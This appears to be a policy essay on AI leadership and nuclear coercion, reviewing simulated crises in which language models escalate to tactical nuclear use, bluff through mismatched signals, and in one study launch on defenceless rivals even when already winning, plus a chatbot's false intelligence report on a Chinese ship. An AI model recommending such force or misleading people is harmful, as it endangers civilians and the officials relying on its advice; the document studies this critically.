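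In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail. One weakened the digital signature scheme HAWK, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

The December announcement led defenders to act even though they did not know how the attacks worked. They already had replacement standards, which used different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to adopt these standards faster. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued by Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

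The companies were not making a threat and wanted defenders to respond, but a government that tried to coerce a rival with such a discovery would have set off the same response. Hiding the method, which worked for stealth aircraft, would not have preserved the advantage for long, because the rival could replace the vulnerable algorithms without understanding what was wrong with them. People also had reason to believe the companies because they were changing their own systems at considerable expense. A government that only claimed it could break a rival's codes would probably have to prove it, for instance by quoting a secret message.

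Keeping the discovery secret was also less valuable because two companies had made it separately, and they warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. But even two companies in a hurry need months to respond, and many organisations will take longer, so a state that knew the method could keep using it for a while. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the state might also be able to read messages it had recorded before the encryption was replaced. A revealed capability can therefore still support a threat with a short deadline, though less well with each month.

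### Why giving in has to bring safety

Schelling argued that every threat needs a promise that the target will be spared if it complies. A state with overwhelming strength will find it especially hard to make that promise credible, because it can easily return with a second demand.

Suppose a state would lose 10 by giving up an island and 30 by resisting. If it expected no further demands, it would give up the island. But if it sees a 50 percent chance that its opponent will later demand something worth 50, its expected loss from giving in is 35, and it should resist. Now suppose the opponent acquires better weapons, which raise the loss from resisting to 40. If the chance of a second demand stays the same, the opponent's threat works. But if the new weapons also raise that chance to 80 percent, the expected loss from giving in is 50, and the threat fails again.

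Some of the successes that Sechser and Fuhrmann list came with assurances. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Haiti's military ruler left power in 1994 with an amnesty and a home in exile.

Iraq gave in to an American threat over weapons inspectors in 1997 but defied a similar one in 1998. Among other changes, the United States had by then passed a law supporting the removal of Saddam Hussein's government, which left him with less to gain from cooperating.

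A state finds it hardest to accept a demand that would leave it less able to resist the next one. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has pointed to Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

A leader in AI would probably want to make demands of this kind, such as that a rival close its AI projects, hand over its chips or accept permanent monitoring. A rival that complied would lose its best means of punishing the leader for breaking a promise, and would have to rely on restraint measures like those Patell and Guest consider. The leader might have more success with smaller demands. China could leave a disputed reef and still defend itself, but it would be less sure it could do so if it had closed its largest data centres.

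## How AI systems and their users behave in crises

Whether a threat succeeds depends on each side's judgement of what the other will do, and governments are starting to use AI to help make those judgements. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still push a crisis towards war before anyone has to decide whether to use them. A model may recommend a forceful action, people may trust a false report that a model helped to write, or events may move too fast for anyone to catch a mistake. A one-sided lead in AI would affect each of these dangers differently.

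### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne's earlier theory predicted that machines would handle escalation differently from people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, he tested how language models handle it by having them play the leaders of two nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

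The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. The crises included a threat to an ally, a contest over resources and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose an action and a public signal of what it intended to do. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

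| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Full nuclear wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, by choice |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at the level of tactical use. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times.

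Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Whichever side acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain ended the game. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both prefer a settlement to victory in 1962, but a model had little to gain from one because none of the ways to win rewarded compromise.

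GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but accidents escalated its actions to that level in two games. In one it had issued a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had ordered a series of tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". Stopping just short of full nuclear war is not very safe if the last step can happen by accident. If each such action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, a state that takes five has about a 41 percent chance of at least one accident.

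### The superiority paradox

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear strength than its opponents, 57 percent against 43, but lost every time. Payne calls this the superiority paradox. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then followed through, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. They rated its resolve highly credible about half the time, but they believed it was resolved to hold back.

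GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

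The result fits the theory of brinkmanship, in which a bigger arsenal helps only if it makes its owner more willing to take risks, or makes the opponent think it has. A large lead in AI could likewise fail to help a state whose rivals were confident that it would never use its capabilities.

However, 57 to 43 is a small advantage, and GPT-5.2's opponents could still retaliate. The paradox does not apply to a state that can take what it wants by force, because it doesn't need its rival to believe anything.

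Four games is also a very small sample. A model that loses four in a row could still have a true chance of winning as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The contrast with the deadline games is somewhat stronger evidence. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random across its 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3 percent of the time. But the two games that ended in accidental nuclear war appear to be among its six wins. If they are not counted as wins, it won four of its eight deadline games.

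The difference between the two groups of games is probably real, but the deadline may not have caused it. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features.

The scripts may also have influenced the results. They described one leader as cautious and worried about his image, and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was partly repeating its instructions. In every game about a shift in power, models argued for acting before their chance disappeared, but the scenario had told them that the opportunity might not come again, so these games are weak evidence that a model would arrive at the logic of preventive war without prompting. Payne replies that each model played both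 leaders and kept its own style, which is a good reason to think the models differ.

### What newer experiments confirm and overturn

Two studies from 2024, using models that are now several generations old, shaped expectations about AI in crises. Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario did.

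Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48 percent, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

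Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows that the escalation seen in simulations in 2024 was not a fixed property of language models. But their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature goes too far. They tested one small model with ten games per setting, and the countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days under every instruction.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests newer and larger models. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers, and in the escalation scenarios they chose between using no force, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at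 8 to 22 percent. Sudden jumps to nuclear war therefore seem unusual for newer models, at least when they answer a single question and no opponent reacts.

The experiment confirms that models are inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a government that asks it once in each of ten crises has an 89 percent chance of getting that advice at least once. Asking five times and following the majority would reduce the chance in any one crisis from 20 percent to about 6 percent, but it would not help if the model consistently gave bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

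Models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. According to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier study by Jensen and others found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, though it measured escalation more generally. Some of the variation may be reasonable, since the models often cited real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

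None of these newer experiments included human players, so they neither confirm nor overturn the finding that models can be more aggressive than experts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that studies of this kind often find that models tend to escalate and that they differ widely from one another. The differences between models now look better established than the tendency to escalate.

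### Advising a state whose rival cannot retaliate

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a one-sided lead. Nine models advised a fictional state, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game without risk of retaliation. Alpha was losing in one version, level with Beta in another, and so far ahead in the third that it would win without launching. The table shows how often some of the models launched in 30 attempts at each version.

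| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |

In tests run in English, GPT-5.2 destroyed a defenceless opponent every time, even when it had already won. Yet the same model hardly ever chose nuclear use in Jensen's experiment. In Payne's, it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the six without, counting its game against itself as two. Behaviour evidently depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

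Touchent's task strongly encouraged a launch. It presented the decision as a move in an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Touchent chose the game format because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The results show what models do when victory is the only stated goal. A real government would have other goals too, but it might leave them out of its instructions, which is the principal-agent problem that Payne described.

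The Japanese results show that a seemingly harmless setting can change a model's advice. In a separate test, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Moral language may be part of the reason. In the English version of the game in which Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 attempts where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language, so changing the language would not solve the problem for every model.

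People, too, are sometimes tempted to use a one-sided advantage. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran wargames with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. Many of those who could exploit it did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

A lead in AI could therefore make the leader's own systems safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. A state that is winning has less reason to gamble, and most of the models that sometimes held back launched less often when they were ahead. But a lead that removed the rival's ability to retaliate would also remove a reason for restraint, and several models showed very little restraint when the rival could not retaliate. These models took the most extreme action most often when they were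 behind, as the rival would be, although a real state in that position would usually have to fear retaliation.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government can also make its nuclear threats harder to withdraw by letting a computer carry them out. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find nuclear threats more convincing when an AI system controls the launch. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) later that year. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the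 other an AI system will launch as soon as Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

In the first survey, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line rose from 11 to 20 percent. The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for the second survey, people still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

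MPs reacted differently. They thought Russia was about equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions, at roughly 39 percent, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the machine, or that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but with a sample of 117 MPs, the true difference in support could easily be smaller.

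The experiments probably overstate how useful automation would be. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the target would have trouble confirming this because it cannot see what the other side's software will do. A government could announce an automatic system and quietly keep a person in charge.

A weaker nuclear state would also be more tempted to automate its launches than a state that leads in AI, which has other ways to apply pressure. The weaker state might see an automatic launch system as its best protection against a disarming strike. A one-sided lead would therefore increase the danger from such systems. The leader might add to that danger by trying to hack into one, because a failed attempt to disable it could trigger a launch.

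### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of AI contributing to a real crisis involved a false intelligence report, not automatic weapons. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces planned to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the error in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

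An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse a Chinese ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the material on board. Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned interception and called it off.

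*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. The basic story is credible, but how close the incident came to war is one source's opinion. If American forces had boarded the ship and found nothing, China would have been furious, though it might well have only protested.

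An earlier case suggests as much. In 1993, without any help from AI, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until inspectors in a Saudi port found none. The incident ended without violence, but in 2026 the United States was already fighting in the region, so everyone had less reason to be patient.

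The chatbot made a factual error, and people acted on it. It did not recommend force, so this was not the kind of escalation that Payne's games measure. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Biddle stresses that the incident happened under direct human supervision. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not help much if that person's information is false.

### When people trust the output too much

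Automation bias is the habit of accepting a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. It is especially dangerous for nuclear forces because leaders see only the end of a long chain of sensors, analysts and summaries. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout this chain, including in conventional systems connected to it, may give leaders "false confidence" in what they think they know.

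During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on as a real attack. An officer who had seen the system give the right answer thousands of times might have trusted it.

The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Soviet officials fed it mainly information that supported their fears. Its output contributed to a scare in late 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer. A modern AI could analyse far more data, but it could make the same mistake if its users selected that data in the same way.

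A more accurate AI system can let more mistakes reach a leader if the officers who check its reports trust it too much. Suppose a system makes an error in 5 percent of its reports, and officers catch 80 percent of the errors. One report in 100 then reaches the leader with an error. If a better system makes errors in only 2 percent of its reports, but officers catch only 40 percent of them, the figure rises to 1.2 in 100.

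For this reason, a state with a large lead could be more likely than its rivals to trust its AI too much. Its systems would have the best record, so its officers would find it hardest to justify overruling them. It would also use AI for more tasks. The leader could reduce this risk by having a second system or a human team check important reports without seeing the first system's answer. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship was apparently easy enough to find once somebody looked.

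The weaker state would have less accurate AI systems, though its officers might trust them less. The leading state could also feed these systems false data. That might help it win a battle, but in a nuclear crisis the false data could convince the weaker state that an attack was coming.

### When there is no time to check

The ship's crew and the American forces preparing to board it were lucky that the operation took time to organise. People have only minutes to catch an error in a missile warning. Computers can also react to each other faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Prices soon recovered, but a military exchange at that speed could do irreversible damage.

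Lost time makes the other two dangers worse because officers have little chance to question a false report or ask a model the same question five times. If Payne's deadline effect is real, time pressure can also change what the model recommends. A model that seemed restrained in an unhurried test might therefore behave differently when a deadline is close.

AI can also save time. It could detect an attack earlier, or complete in seconds an analysis that used to take an hour. Whether people get more time to think depends on how the government uses the time saved. Admiral Cooper described American operations in Iran as acting before the enemy could react, and a commander with that aim will use the time to move faster.

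Of the three dangers, lost time would affect the leader and its rival most differently. The leader would have earlier warning and more secure forces, so it could wait before acting. Its rival would be under pressure to adopt launch on warning or automatic retaliation, and the leader's safety would then depend on the judgement of a frightened opponent with worse information.

That gives the leader a reason to improve its rival's warning systems as well as its own, even though doing so would give up part of its advantage. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share data on missile launches, but it never opened.
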